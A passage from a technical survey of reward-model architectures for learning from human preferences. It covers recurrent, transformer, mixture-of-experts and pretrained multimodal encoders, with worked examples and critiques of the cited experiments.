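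Every LSTM predicts returns much better than the per-step network. In the Key task, the typical error falls from about 2.8 points to 0.6 or 0.7. The return LSTM has the lowest error there, but its lead over the skip LSTM is smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

The designs differ in how well they predict rewards. The return LSTM predicts returns well, but in the Timer task its reward error is almost 500 times that of the per-step network, which has no memory. The reward LSTM avoids these extreme errors. However, it predicts rewards no better than the per-step network in the Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander tasks, even though it fits the returns far better. The skip LSTM has the lowest average reward error in all five tasks, though in Lunar Lander its advantage over the per-step network is well within the uncertainty.

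A network with memory can fit the same return labels with many different reward functions, which may explain why a good fit to returns doesn't guarantee good rewards. If the agent stands in the treasure zone from step 61 to step 100, the correct reward is 1 at each of those steps. But the network could count the steps and give all 40 points at step 100. Every episode has the same length, so this reward would match every label. An agent trained on it would face the kind of delay that RUDDER was designed to remove. A designer who has only human labels cannot measure the reward error, so it helps to plot the predicted rewards for a few trajectories and look for sudden spikes.

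The Lunar Lander figures need more caution than the rest because Early and colleagues trained ten models of each design but averaged only the five with the lowest reward error. Some of the LSTMs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, close to the per-step network's 2.297. These models predicted many negative rewards, although the true rewards were never negative, and offset them with positive rewards that were too large. An output function that discouraged negative values reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Selecting models by reward error requires the true reward, but a designer with only return labels could still find most of the stuck models by their high return error and train again from different starting weights.

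The successful models' errors were also larger than they look, because the labels were returns divided by 100. An error of 0.501 corresponds to roughly 70 points in an episode whose return can reach several hundred.

### Wrong labels and the contents of the memory

Early and colleagues tested the effect of labelling mistakes by swapping the labels of up to half the trajectories. The skip LSTM remained the best model in most cases. At least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before it performed as badly as the per-step network with perfect labels, except when measured by reward error in the Timer task.

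This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the LSTM, since a per-step network cannot fit these tasks even with perfect labels. Human mistakes also follow patterns, unlike randomly swapped labels. A labeller who often forgets whether the agent collected the key will repeatedly overrate the same kind of trajectory, and a model with memory may learn to reproduce that error.

Early and colleagues plotted the memory of the best model of each design, which was possible because the memory held only two numbers. In the skip LSTM trained on the Timer task, the memory moved along a curve as time passed, with a gap around step 50, when the treasure's reward changes sign. In the Moving task, it encoded time and the direction the zone was moving. In Lunar Lander, it separated the steps before and after the craft had spent long enough on the pad. The memories of the other two designs were less clearly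 separated.

In the Key task, the memory formed separate groups for "key" and "no key", as the single-cell example would suggest. It also split by the agent's horizontal position, which reflected the two places where episodes began, and changed again when the agent entered the treasure zone. So the memory held information about the present that the head could have taken from the current features.

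The researchers also ran hand-written trajectories through the models. In one for the Charger task, the agent moves in and out of the charging zone. The memory followed these movements, and one could read the charge level from it. In the Timer task, the predicted reward took two steps to change from negative to positive, whereas the true reward changes immediately. In the Moving task, the predicted reward was noisy at the edges of the zone, which fits the high errors in that column.

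Handwritten trajectories are a useful test for a memory of any size. For the key task, a designer could compare the predicted rewards for an agent that collects the key and then enters the treasure zone, one that goes straight to the treasure, and one that collects the key after leaving the treasure zone. The test is especially important if the agent also receives the memory vector as input, because errors in the memory then affect its decisions as well as its rewards.

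### From returns to human comparisons

Returns are much more informative labels than comparisons because they also show how much better one trajectory is than another and the absolute level of each. Early and colleagues had 5,000 returns for each of the smaller tasks, far more information than a few hundred comparisons provide. They say that their labels differ from real human feedback mainly in form, number and noisiness, but they tested only the effect of noise.

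The reward LSTM and the skip LSTM can be trained on comparisons without changing their architecture. Each produces a reward at every step, so the designer can sum the rewards over each segment and replace the squared error with the Bradley-Terry loss. Kim and colleagues later trained an LSTM reward model on human comparisons, so the approach is feasible. However, the errors in the tables are weak evidence of how accurate such a model will be.

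Short segments, unlike whole trajectories, can omit history that the reward depends on. If a segment starts after the agent has collected the key, the network begins with an empty memory, and the label is misleading in the same way as for a badly cropped segment. If the labellers know what happened earlier, the network should first read the preceding steps to fill its memory, then sum rewards only over the segment. If the labellers don't know, the network should start at the beginning of the segment with an empty memory.

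Choosing the size of the memory is also harder outside these experiments. Early and colleagues knew that two numbers were enough for each of their tasks, because they had written the rewards. An LSTM with too few cells cannot store what the reward depends on, but adding too many can let it memorise a small set of labels. With 32 input features, an LSTM has 280 parameters if it has two cells and about 25,000 if it has 64. It seems sensible to start with a few cells and add more only while the loss on held-out comparisons keeps falling.

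### Long sequences and newer recurrent models

Gates reduce the fading of gradients but do not eliminate it. A forget gate of 0.99 keeps 37% of the gradient over 100 steps but only 0.7% over 500. According to the long version of *RUDDER*, recurrent networks that lose the gradient this way first learn to predict from recent inputs and often keep doing so, because no small change to their weights makes better use of older inputs. In the key task, such a network might learn an average value for the treasure zone and never connect it with the key.

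RUDDER sometimes fixes the forget gate at 1 for its own calculations. The gradient along the cell then reaches every step at full strength, but the cell can no longer discard anything, so small unwanted inputs can add up over a long episode and make its content drift. RUDDER counters this with negative biases that keep the input gate nearly closed by default.

Collecting labels more often also shortens the gradient's path. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* considers rewards given for a stretch of steps within an episode, such as the steps that complete one task while driving. If people judge each stretch, the gradient from each judgment passes back through fewer steps, although the memory may still have to carry information from one stretch to the next.

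State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks with a linear memory update,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are either fixed or depend only on the current input. This lets a computer process all the steps of a recorded segment in parallel, while an LSTM has to wait for each output before it can compute the next gates. A state-space layer can take the place of the LSTM in the skip design, with the same feature extractor, head and loss. It gives up some flexibility in return. If $A_t$ multiplies each component of the memory separately by a number between 0 and 1, the memory has the same trouble with the on-off switch as an LSTM whose gates ignore the previous output.

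Zolnouri and Cayci's explicit belief update is also recurrent, but its memory has a fixed meaning, so a designer can check it against cases with a known answer. With an LSTM or state-space layer, the designer doesn't have to list the hidden states in advance, but has to work out afterwards what the memory represents.

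## Transformer encoders for behaviour segments

An LSTM has to carry information through fifty updates to connect a key with a treasure fifty steps later. A transformer can attend directly to the step where the agent took the key, provided that step is still in its input. Kim and colleagues built their reward model, the Preference Transformer, around this use of attention. A causal transformer produces a reward for every step of a segment, and a further attention layer weights each reward's contribution to the segment's score.

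### A reward for every step

The transformer takes a segment of $H$ steps as $2H$ tokens, one for each state and one for each action. Linear layers turn the states and actions into vectors of 256 numbers, and the model adds a learned time embedding, a vector that depends only on the step's position in the segment. The state and action from one step share a time embedding, which marks them as belonging together. The embedding also encodes the order of the steps. Attention takes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on order, so without the embedding a single causal layer would give a step the same output if the steps before it were rearranged.

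Each token produces a query $q$, an address $k$ (usually called a key, which would be confusing here) and a value $v$. The attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the address at $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}.$$

The output at position $i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. The sum stops at $i$ because the attention is causal.

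Suppose the agent takes the key at step 10 and stands in the treasure zone at step 60, by which point the input contains 120 tokens. If the match score for the token that records the pickup exceeds every other score by 8, that token gets 96% of the attention, and the output is almost entirely its value. If the lead is only 3, the token gets 14%, and the other 119 tokens dilute its value in the output. In training, the gradient from the treasure step reaches the pickup through this one average, so it doesn't have to pass back through fifty recurrent updates.

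The causal part of the model has one layer with four attention heads. Each head has its own queries, addresses and values, so one head can look up the key while another compares recent positions to measure speed. For each step $t$, the layer outputs a vector $x_t$ that depends only on the states and actions up to that step, and a linear map turns $x_t$ into the reward $\hat r_t$. An agent can therefore receive the reward while it is still acting.

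Kim and colleagues trained the model on segments of 100 steps. In a maze task with 1,000 labels, training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. They note that more layers and longer training can improve results, and they used three layers and eight attention heads for the double backflip.

### Importance weights

The last layer is bidirectional, which means that each position can use later steps as well as earlier ones. It computes a query and an address from each $x_t$ but uses the reward $\hat r_t$ itself as the value. Its output at position $i$ is therefore a weighted average of the rewards in the segment,

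$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it}\,\hat r_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it} = 1.$$

The score of the segment is the mean of these outputs. Swapping the order of the two sums gives each step a single weight:

$$R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}.$$

The attention from each of the $H$ positions sums to 1, so the weights sum to $H/H = 1$. The score is therefore a weighted average of the rewards and lies between the lowest and highest reward.

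A segment of three steps shows the calculation. Suppose the layer computes these attention values:

| Attention from | To step 1 | To step 2 | To step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Step 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Step 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Importance weight (column mean) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Segment A has rewards of (0, 0, 3). The three outputs are 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7, and their mean is 2.4. Segment B has rewards of (2, 2, 0). In general the model computes different weights for each segment, but if B has the same weights as A, its score is $0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4$. The difference is 2, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 0.88 that the labeller will prefer A. With a plain sum of rewards, A scores 3 and B scores 4, and the probability is 0.27.

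The weights also change how the model learns from a label. With a plain sum, the gradient is the same for every step's reward in a segment. Here, if the labeller chooses A, the gradient raises the reward for A's third step with a strength of $0.8 \times 0.12$, or about 0.1, and the reward for its first step with an eighth of that. The gradient also increases the weight of A's third step, because that step's reward is above the segment's average.

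Because the weights can depend on the whole segment, they can reproduce the peak-end rule, which averages the highest and final moment-by-moment ratings. For ratings of 1, 5, 3, weights of (0, ½, ½) give a score of 4. For ratings of 1, 3, 5, where the final rating is also the highest, weights of (0, 0, 1) give 5.

An average doesn't depend on duration, though, so twenty good steps get the same score as ten equally good ones. This is harmless when all segments have the same length, but not when people compare a short episode with a long one.

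The comparisons don't determine the rewards and the weights separately. Segment A would also score 2.4 if all three of its rewards were 2.4, whatever the weights. Kim and colleagues plotted both quantities for two segments from a maze task. The reward rose as the ant robot approached the goal and fell when it flipped over, while the weight spiked at a turn towards the goal and at the flip. The plots look sensible, but they couldn't be checked because nobody had labelled which moments mattered. The split between reward and weight matters in practice because the agent later receives only the unweighted rewards.

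### Checking the weights against a known answer

In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested a very similar model in a setting where the correct weights were known. Their Composite Delayed Reward Transformer has three causal layers, again with four heads and a width of 256, followed by a bidirectional layer that weights the rewards. It learns from one number for each stretch of behaviour, by minimising the squared error, rather than from comparisons between segments.

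The model sums the outputs $z_i$ instead of averaging them, so the weights in a segment of $n$ steps add up to $n$. With equal attention, every step has a weight of 1 and the score is the plain sum of the rewards. In the three-step example, the weights would be (0.3, 0.3, 2.4) and the scores would be 7.2 and 1.2. In the Bradley-Terry model, these scores would raise the predicted preference for A from 0.88 to 0.998. Switching between summing and averaging therefore changes how confident the model is, unless the rewards are rescaled to compensate.

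Tang and colleagues computed the numbers from a simulator's own step rewards, using several formulas. One was the plain sum. Another emphasised the largest rewards by giving step $t$ the weight

$$\frac{n\,e^{3 r_t}}{\sum_{m} e^{3 r_m}}.$$

For step rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.14, 0.14 and 2.73, so the model receives a score of 2.73 for the whole segment. In a task with a four-legged robot and 25-step segments, the learned weights stayed close to 1 when the scores were plain sums, and peaked at the steps with the highest true reward when the scores emphasised the largest rewards.

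This is better evidence than the maze plots that a weighting layer can find the steps that matter. But the formula that emphasises large rewards has the same form as the model, with weights that add up to $n$, so the model could easily represent the correct answer. The true step rewards were also Markovian, so the experiment tested the weights but not the memory. The labels were numbers instead of comparisons. Agents trained with the model mostly did better than those trained with earlier methods for delayed rewards, though long delays still caused problems.

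### Separate streams for states and actions

The Preference Transformer puts states and actions into one sequence. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) processes them separately before joining them. The paper calls its model multimodal, but the two modalities are states (such as a robot's joint positions) and actions (such as the commands to its motors), not images and text.

The state and action streams first pass through separate three-layer causal transformers, which model patterns over time within each stream. A joint encoder then connects the streams through two causal cross-attention pathways. In one, the states supply the queries and the actions supply the keys and values. The other reverses these roles. The model averages the two pathways' outputs to get one reward per step, and the segment's score is the unweighted sum of those rewards.

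The motivation is that people judge an action in light of the state. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying an object: a smooth, arcing movement may be better if the object is fragile, while a direct path is fine if it is sturdy. The Preference Transformer can also represent such a rule, since its action tokens can attend to its state tokens. Separate streams build the separate processing of states and actions into the architecture, which may help when labels are scarce. The experiments used 100 human comparisons per task.

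Zhao and colleagues also removed each stage in turn. The resulting agents scored lower on all 12 tasks, whether the model lacked the joint encoder or the separate encoders before it. But removing a stage also makes the network smaller, so the result doesn't show that the separation itself improves scores.

PrefMMT has no layer for importance weights. Zhao and colleagues argue that its attention weights the rewards implicitly. Because that attention is causal, the reward for a stumble cannot depend on whether the robot recovers afterwards, whereas an importance weight in the Preference Transformer can. PrefMMT can compensate by adding reward at the recovery, since that reward can depend on the earlier stumble. The agent then receives the correction as part of its reward.

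### Several experts for labellers who disagree

All these models learn a single set of rewards, even if some labellers care about steadiness and others about speed. *PrefMoE*, which Yuan and colleagues published in May 2026, extends PrefMMT for datasets with many labellers. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which several subnetworks process the same input and a small network, the router, sets how much each one contributes.

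The state and action encoders are shared. Only the joint encoder exists in four copies, the experts, each with its own cross-attention weights. The model scores a segment as follows:

1. It adds the encoded state and action at each step, averages the results over the segment, and applies a linear layer and a normalisation. This gives a summary vector of 128 numbers.
2. The router, a network with two layers, turns the summary into four positive weights that add up to 1.
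3. Each expert produces its own reward for every step.
4. The final reward at a step is the average of the four experts' rewards, using the router's weights. The segment's score is the sum of these rewards.

The router's weights are the same for every step of a segment. During training they depend on the whole segment, including its end, so the rewards are not strictly causal. When computing rewards for the agent, the model uses a window of recent steps.

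The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a balancing penalty. The penalty is the squared difference between each expert's average router weight over a batch and ¼, summed over the four experts and multiplied by 0.01. If the router gave one expert all the weight, the penalty would be only 0.0075, compared with a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.693 for a model that guesses. Yet Yuan and colleagues report that without the penalty, the router settled on a single expert within 1,000 passes through the data.

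The experiments varied the number of experts on six simulated walking and running tasks, with 2,000 comparisons per task from a pool of 100 crowd workers. With one expert, the model is identical to PrefMMT. A second expert raised the average agent score from 77.4 to 81.6, and using four raised it to 84.3. Extra experts also add parameters, and averaging several outputs usually reduces errors even when the experts have learned the same thing, so the higher scores alone don't show that the experts specialise.

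Varying the number of labellers gives stronger evidence that the gain doesn't come only from the extra parameters. Yuan and colleagues drew the same number of comparisons from pools of 10, 25, 50 and 100 people. With 10 people, four experts had almost no advantage over one. As the pool grew, agents trained on PrefMMT's rewards performed worse, while those trained on PrefMoE's performed about the same. Extra parameters alone should have helped with 10 labellers too.

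In another experiment, some of the labels were deliberately reversed. The comparison included a per-step ensemble with a filter that excludes or reverses labels far from the ensemble's predictions.

| Model | Agent score, original labels | With a further 30% reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | about 74 | 12% |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 57.0 | 26% |
| Per-step ensemble with filter | 67.3 | 59.8 | 11% |

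Yuan and colleagues suggest that the router sends wrongly labelled pairs to a general-purpose expert, which protects the other experts. But the router receives the behaviour and not the label, and the labels were reversed at random, so it could single out those pairs only by memorising them. Averaging over the experts seems a simpler explanation.

The same limitation applies to real disagreement between labellers. Suppose half of them prefer a slow, steady robot and the other half a fast, wobbly one. The router receives the same two segments whoever is judging them, so the model gives one probability for the pair, which can be no better than 50%. The experts can learn to apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour, but the model would need the labeller's identity as an input to learn that people judge the same behaviour by different criteria.

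### Looking up distant events

Whether a transformer is the right encoder depends partly on what it has to remember. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a useful quantity, the reward memory length. It is the smallest number $n$ for which the last $n$ observations predict the current reward as well as the full history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \text{full history}, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \text{last } n \text{ observations}, a_t].$$

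A reward for speed needs a history of two observations if each observation shows only positions. A reward that depends on whether the agent picked up a key earlier may need the whole episode.

A transformer's input has to be at least as long as the stretch of history the reward depends on. A Preference Transformer with a 100-step input cannot use information about a key collected 101 steps ago. An LSTM has no fixed cutoff, although it may gradually lose earlier information. Extending the transformer's window takes more computation because the number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the window's length.

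Attention is very good at recall within the window. Ni and colleagues trained agents with either LSTM or transformer policies, and the transformers solved tasks that required remembering an observation from 1,500 steps earlier. Using a transformer did not help agents work out which past action deserved credit for a later reward. The transformers also needed a lot of data, even in some tasks with only short-term dependencies.

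Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) also found in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* that a transformer policy clearly beat an LSTM on tasks that required only long-term recall. A linear recurrent network, from the same broad family as state-space models, did about as well as the transformer, so long-term recall does not require attention.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Some facts can be determined only by combining several past steps. If each press of a switch turns a light on or off, whether the light is on depends on whether the number of presses so far is odd or even (its parity). A recurrent network can track this by storing one bit and flipping it at each press, but a transformer has no such running state and has to compute the answer from all the presses at once.

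If an attention head gives every step equal weight, its output is the share of steps with a press. In a window of 100 steps, 50 presses give 0.50 and 51 give 0.51. The light is off in one case and on in the other, so the rest of the network has to turn a difference of 0.01 into opposite rewards. With 1,000 steps, the difference is 0.001.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that in a transformer with fixed weights and soft attention, changing one earlier input changes the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length. As sequences get longer, the model's predictions for odd and even counts become indistinguishable, so its loss on parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even) approaches that of guessing. Hahn also proved that a variant that attends only to the best-matching position cannot compute parity once the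 input is long enough.

The limit for soft attention can be overcome. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy, and used layer normalisation, which can magnify small differences, to bring its loss close to zero. Their construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

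Some history-dependent rewards are harder to compute than parity. Suppose five closed containers look alike, only one is full, and a robot keeps swapping them. The reward for picking up a container depends on where the full one is now, and the effect of each swap depends on the positions left by the previous ones. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision cannot solve this problem for sequences of every length. The result assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that some step-by-step computations cannot be done in a fixed number of parallel stages.

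Merrill and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to common state-space models, including S4 and Mamba, despite their recurrent form. These models either keep the matrix $A_t$ in their memory update fixed or restrict it to scaling each component separately. The limit disappears if $A_t$ can be any matrix that depends on the input. The model can then represent a swap of containers 1 and 3 with the matrix that exchanges the first and third components.

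In their experiments, the networks had to report the running result of a sequence of operations with 60 possible outcomes. A simple one-layer recurrent network and a state-space model with an unrestricted $A_t$ both learned this for long sequences. When the order of the operations mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

Additional layers help because a network can combine operations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for eight swaps and seven for 100. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that transformer language models trained on such problems learn a procedure much like this. Some first use parity to rule out part of the possible answers. So a deep transformer can track a changing state over a limited length, but the standard Preference Transformer has only one causal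 layer, which leaves little room for repeated rounds.

Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed the contrast. *M$^2$RNN* (2026) argues for new recurrent networks with a nonlinear update, because following a chess game or evaluating a program can be at least as hard as tracking the five containers. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the swapping problem into code with occasional print statements that reveal the current state. Linear recurrent networks designed for state tracking did well, while transformers still failed. But when some of the actions were hidden, linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones. A reward model faces a similar problem if some of the container moves happen out of view and a lid is opened only occasionally.

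### How much this matters for a reward model

These studies concern language models, artificial sequences and the policies of agents, and none trained a reward model on human comparisons. The theorems apply to sequences that grow without limit, while a preference segment often has 100 or 200 steps. In the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, the network received the correct answer at every step, whereas a reward model receives one label for each pair of segments. With so little information, even a recurrent network that could track the containers might not learn to do so.

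Failures in control can also have simpler causes. Lu and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots with either the positions or the speeds hidden. The transformer averaged 39 points over eight tasks, the LSTM 75 and the linear recurrent network 88. The paper states that the LSTM beat the transformer on all eight tasks, but the transformer scored higher on three of them in the paper's results. With the full state visible, the three networks performed about equally well, which suggests that the hidden information caused the gap.

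Lu and colleagues connect these results to the theory of state tracking, but a limit on tracking long sequences cannot explain all of them. Ni and colleagues estimate that the tasks with visible positions require a memory of only two steps, enough to calculate a speed. On one of these tasks, controlling a hopping robot, the transformer scored 24 and the LSTM scored 184. The transformer probably needed more data or different training.

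Attention can easily represent most of the history effects described so far. To determine whether the table has been wiped or the agent has the key, the model only has to find one earlier event. A total, such as the number of rotations in a jump, is an average multiplied by the number of steps. Recurrence has a clearer advantage when events repeatedly reverse or rearrange something that the observations don't show. A designer who suspects such a case can write two trajectories that differ only in one early press of the switch, then check whether the reward model still distinguishes them as the time between the press and the reward increases.

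## Pretrained encoders for text, images and video

A few thousand comparisons can't teach a network what words mean or how to recognize a drawer from the side. Designers therefore start with a network that has learned these things from other data, and use the comparisons to teach it what people prefer.

*Probing Preference Representations* kept language models fixed and trained a linear classifier on their final features to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The classifier was right 80.4% of the time with features from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, and 86.5% and 90.9% of the time with features from two reward models built on Llama 3.1 at the same size. For helpfulness, the figures were 66.3%, 69.8% and 71.1%. Preference training improved the features, but much of the information was already in them. The classifiers needed over 12,000 labelled answers per task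 to extract it.

### Why the score comes from the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The linear head of a standard reward model takes only the vector at the final token as input. With causal attention, only that position can use the whole text.

Suppose the answer to a question about Australia is "The capital is Sydney. Sorry, that's wrong, it's Canberra." The vector at "Sydney" cannot reflect the correction, which comes later, but the final vector can reflect both sentences and how they relate. A reward model that scored each word separately and added up the scores would not capture how the second sentence changes the value of the first.

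Some pretrained encoders use bidirectional attention, so the head can take its input from a special marker at the start. Liu and colleagues mention another option, pooling the vectors from all positions.

Developers often tune such models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. This reduces the computing resources needed for training and limits how far a small set of comparisons can change the model.

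### Spreading the score over the tokens

An agent that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 choices but receives a single score at the end, which does not show which tokens earned it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's own attention to divide the score among the tokens. The method takes the last layer's attention from the final position to each token, averages it over the attention heads, and rescales it to add up to 1 over the answer. Each token's reward is the resulting weight multiplied by the score. If an answer of four tokens scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the token rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4.

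The rewards still add up to 2. As with RUDDER, each answer's total reward is unchanged, so the best policy stays the same if there is no discounting. Chan and colleagues prove this through potential-based shaping, a standard way to add rewards without changing the best policy. Their potential depends partly on the finished answer, but the theorem they cite requires one that depends only on the text so far, a requirement that the argument from totals doesn't have.

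They compared their method with giving the whole reward at the end and with spreading it evenly over the tokens. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | All at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
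| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention clearly helped with the film reviews, where the reward came from a sentiment classifier instead of a model of preferences. In the dialogue task, spreading the reward evenly achieved about 86% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from having a reward at every token, regardless of how it was divided. The difference for summaries is within the uncertainty. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be up to 160 tokens long, training with a single final reward often failed, while training with the evenly spread reward remained stable.

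Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. If the answer about Australia scores 1 overall, the word "Sydney" gets a positive reward. The method also requires the reward model and the agent to split text into the same tokens.

*RED* (2024) allows both positive and negative rewards. It applies the reward model's head after every token and rewards the token with the change in the score, the same differencing that RUDDER uses. Suppose the score is −0.5 for the prompt alone, −2 after the sentence about Sydney and 1 after the correction. The sentence about Sydney then gets −1.5 in total and the correction gets 3. These add up to 1.5, which is the final score minus the prompt's score. The prompt's score is the same for every answer, so subtracting it doesn't change which answer is best.

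This approach has the same weakness as the return LSTM, because a standard reward model learns only from complete answers. A sentence cut off after "The medicine is not" may receive an almost arbitrary score, so the division of reward among tokens can be noisy.

### Long inputs and conversations

In a longer text, it is harder for the final position to attend to the tokens that matter. In a text of 100 tokens, one decisive token gets half of the attention if its match score exceeds the others by 4.6. In a text of 20,000 tokens, the difference has to be 9.9. The number of pairs of positions also rises from about 5,000 to 200 million.

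*LongRM* (2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models on long contexts. Each test contains a question, a long context, several answers, and the correct judgment with an explanation. The benchmark balances tasks and lengths, and the paper plots accuracy separately for each range of lengths. It tests generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of producing a number from a head.

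Separating the lengths matters because an average can hide poor accuracy at one length. A model that is right on 85% of 900 short items and 55% of 100 long ones still has an overall accuracy of 82%.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten pretrained language models on a public dataset of human preferences between assistant replies in conversations with several turns. Each input was the full conversation followed by one of two replies. With a LoRA-tuned encoder and a scalar head, every model had a ROC-AUC below 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of preferred from rejected replies.

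They then gave the head four extra inputs: the reply's length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. The best result rose to 0.84. An encoder could in principle work out the length or spot a refusal from the text, so the gain suggests that tuning had not extracted all the information in the text. Adding these inputs is the same remedy as the hand-made flag for a wiped table, and it helped even with a large pretrained network.

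These scores describe whole conversations and don't separate the contribution of earlier turns. A designer can check whether an early turn affects the score by changing it. For example, if the user asks for a cake recipe in the fifth message, a recipe with almonds should score lower when the first message mentions a nut allergy.

### Joining pictures and words

A reward model for a robot that follows instructions needs both the images and the instruction. Designs differ mainly in how early they combine the two.

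**Separate encoders, joined at the end.** CLIP, the best-known example, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained on captioned pictures so that matching pairs produce vectors pointing in similar directions. The reward for an image is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the instruction's. This saves computation because the text needs encoding only once. But each image is reduced to a single vector without using the instruction, so the vector may omit details that matter only for that instruction. The reward is also per-step, since it scores one image at a time.

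Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, plotted this reward for a successful door opening. The reward reflected some of the progress but was noisy and often failed to track the door's movement.

With **cross-attention**, the encoders produce one vector for each image patch and each word, and attention connects these vectors before any averaging. The vector for the word "handle" can then include information from the patches that show the handle.

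A **single vision-language model** takes image patches and words as one sequence, and every layer of its pretrained transformer can mix them. This design is the most flexible and needs the most compute to run.

### Human marks on five-minute episodes

DeepMind built an early system with human feedback on both images and language. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent in a simulated house. During five-minute episodes, a person asked the agent questions or gave it instructions, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub".

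Two such episodes are hard to compare because they involve different rooms, requests and conversations, so the raters watched one episode at a time and marked moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

The reward model computes a utility $U$ from everything up to a given moment. Convolutional blocks encode the image, an eight-layer transformer combines it with the text, and an LSTM carries the result forward in time. If there are only positive marks between times $t$ and $t'$, training treats the later moment as preferred, with probability

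$$P = \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big).$$

Negative marks reverse the preference, and the model excludes intervals that contain both positive and negative marks. If the utility $U$ rises from 0.5 to 2.5 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, the predicted probability that the later moment is preferred is 0.88. The agent's reward at each step is the change in $U$.

The reward model has the same architecture as an agent that had learned to imitate people in the same simulated house, and it started from that agent's weights. Continuing to train the reward model on imitation while it learned from the marks improved it. For a third of the episodes, the researchers created a bad example by swapping in an instruction or a reply from another episode.

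Agents trained with this reward succeeded in 89% of live interactions, about 93% of the rate for people in the same role. They also did better than imitation agents with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on scripted rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people. Abramson and colleagues warn that raters' marks tend to reflect what looks good at the moment, so an agent may avoid a step that raters usually mark as a mistake, even when a longer plan requires it.

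Few designers can collect five million marks. Most later work on images and video tries to obtain labels without asking people at all.

### VLP: comparisons that follow from the data

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model without human labels to compare videos of a simulated robot arm under a written instruction. Scripts performed 50 tasks at three levels: expert, random, and a middle level that stopped after half of the task's stages. The 32 runs of each task at each level gave 4,800 videos. Forty-five tasks were for training and five, including closing a drawer and opening a window, were for testing. GPT-4V, a commercial vision-language model, wrote different wordings of each instruction.

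The preferences follow from how the videos were made:

| Videos | Instruction | Label | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the same task | For that task | The more expert one wins | 1 |
| Two from the same task | For another task | Tie | 0.1 |
| One from each of two tasks | For one of them | The matching video wins | 0.5 |

The last rule ranks random movement in the right task above expert performance of the wrong one. This is a strange preference for a person, but it forces the model to use the instruction. Without the rule, accuracy on pairs from different tasks fell from 91.7% to 63.0%, while accuracy on pairs from the same task hardly changed.

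The network takes eight evenly spaced frames from each video. CLIP encoders turn the frames into patch vectors and the instruction into word vectors. If the images are 224 pixels wide and high, patches of 16 pixels give 196 vectors per frame and 1,568 per video. The network applies self-attention within each modality, then cross-attention in both directions between patches and words. It averages the patch vectors and word vectors separately, joins the two averages and passes them to a small perceptron, which gives one score for the whole video. The Bradley-Terry model compares two such scores. Training took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

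On the five unseen tasks, the model's choices matched scripted labels 97.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for plain CLIP similarity and 85.0% for the best of the other pretrained models.

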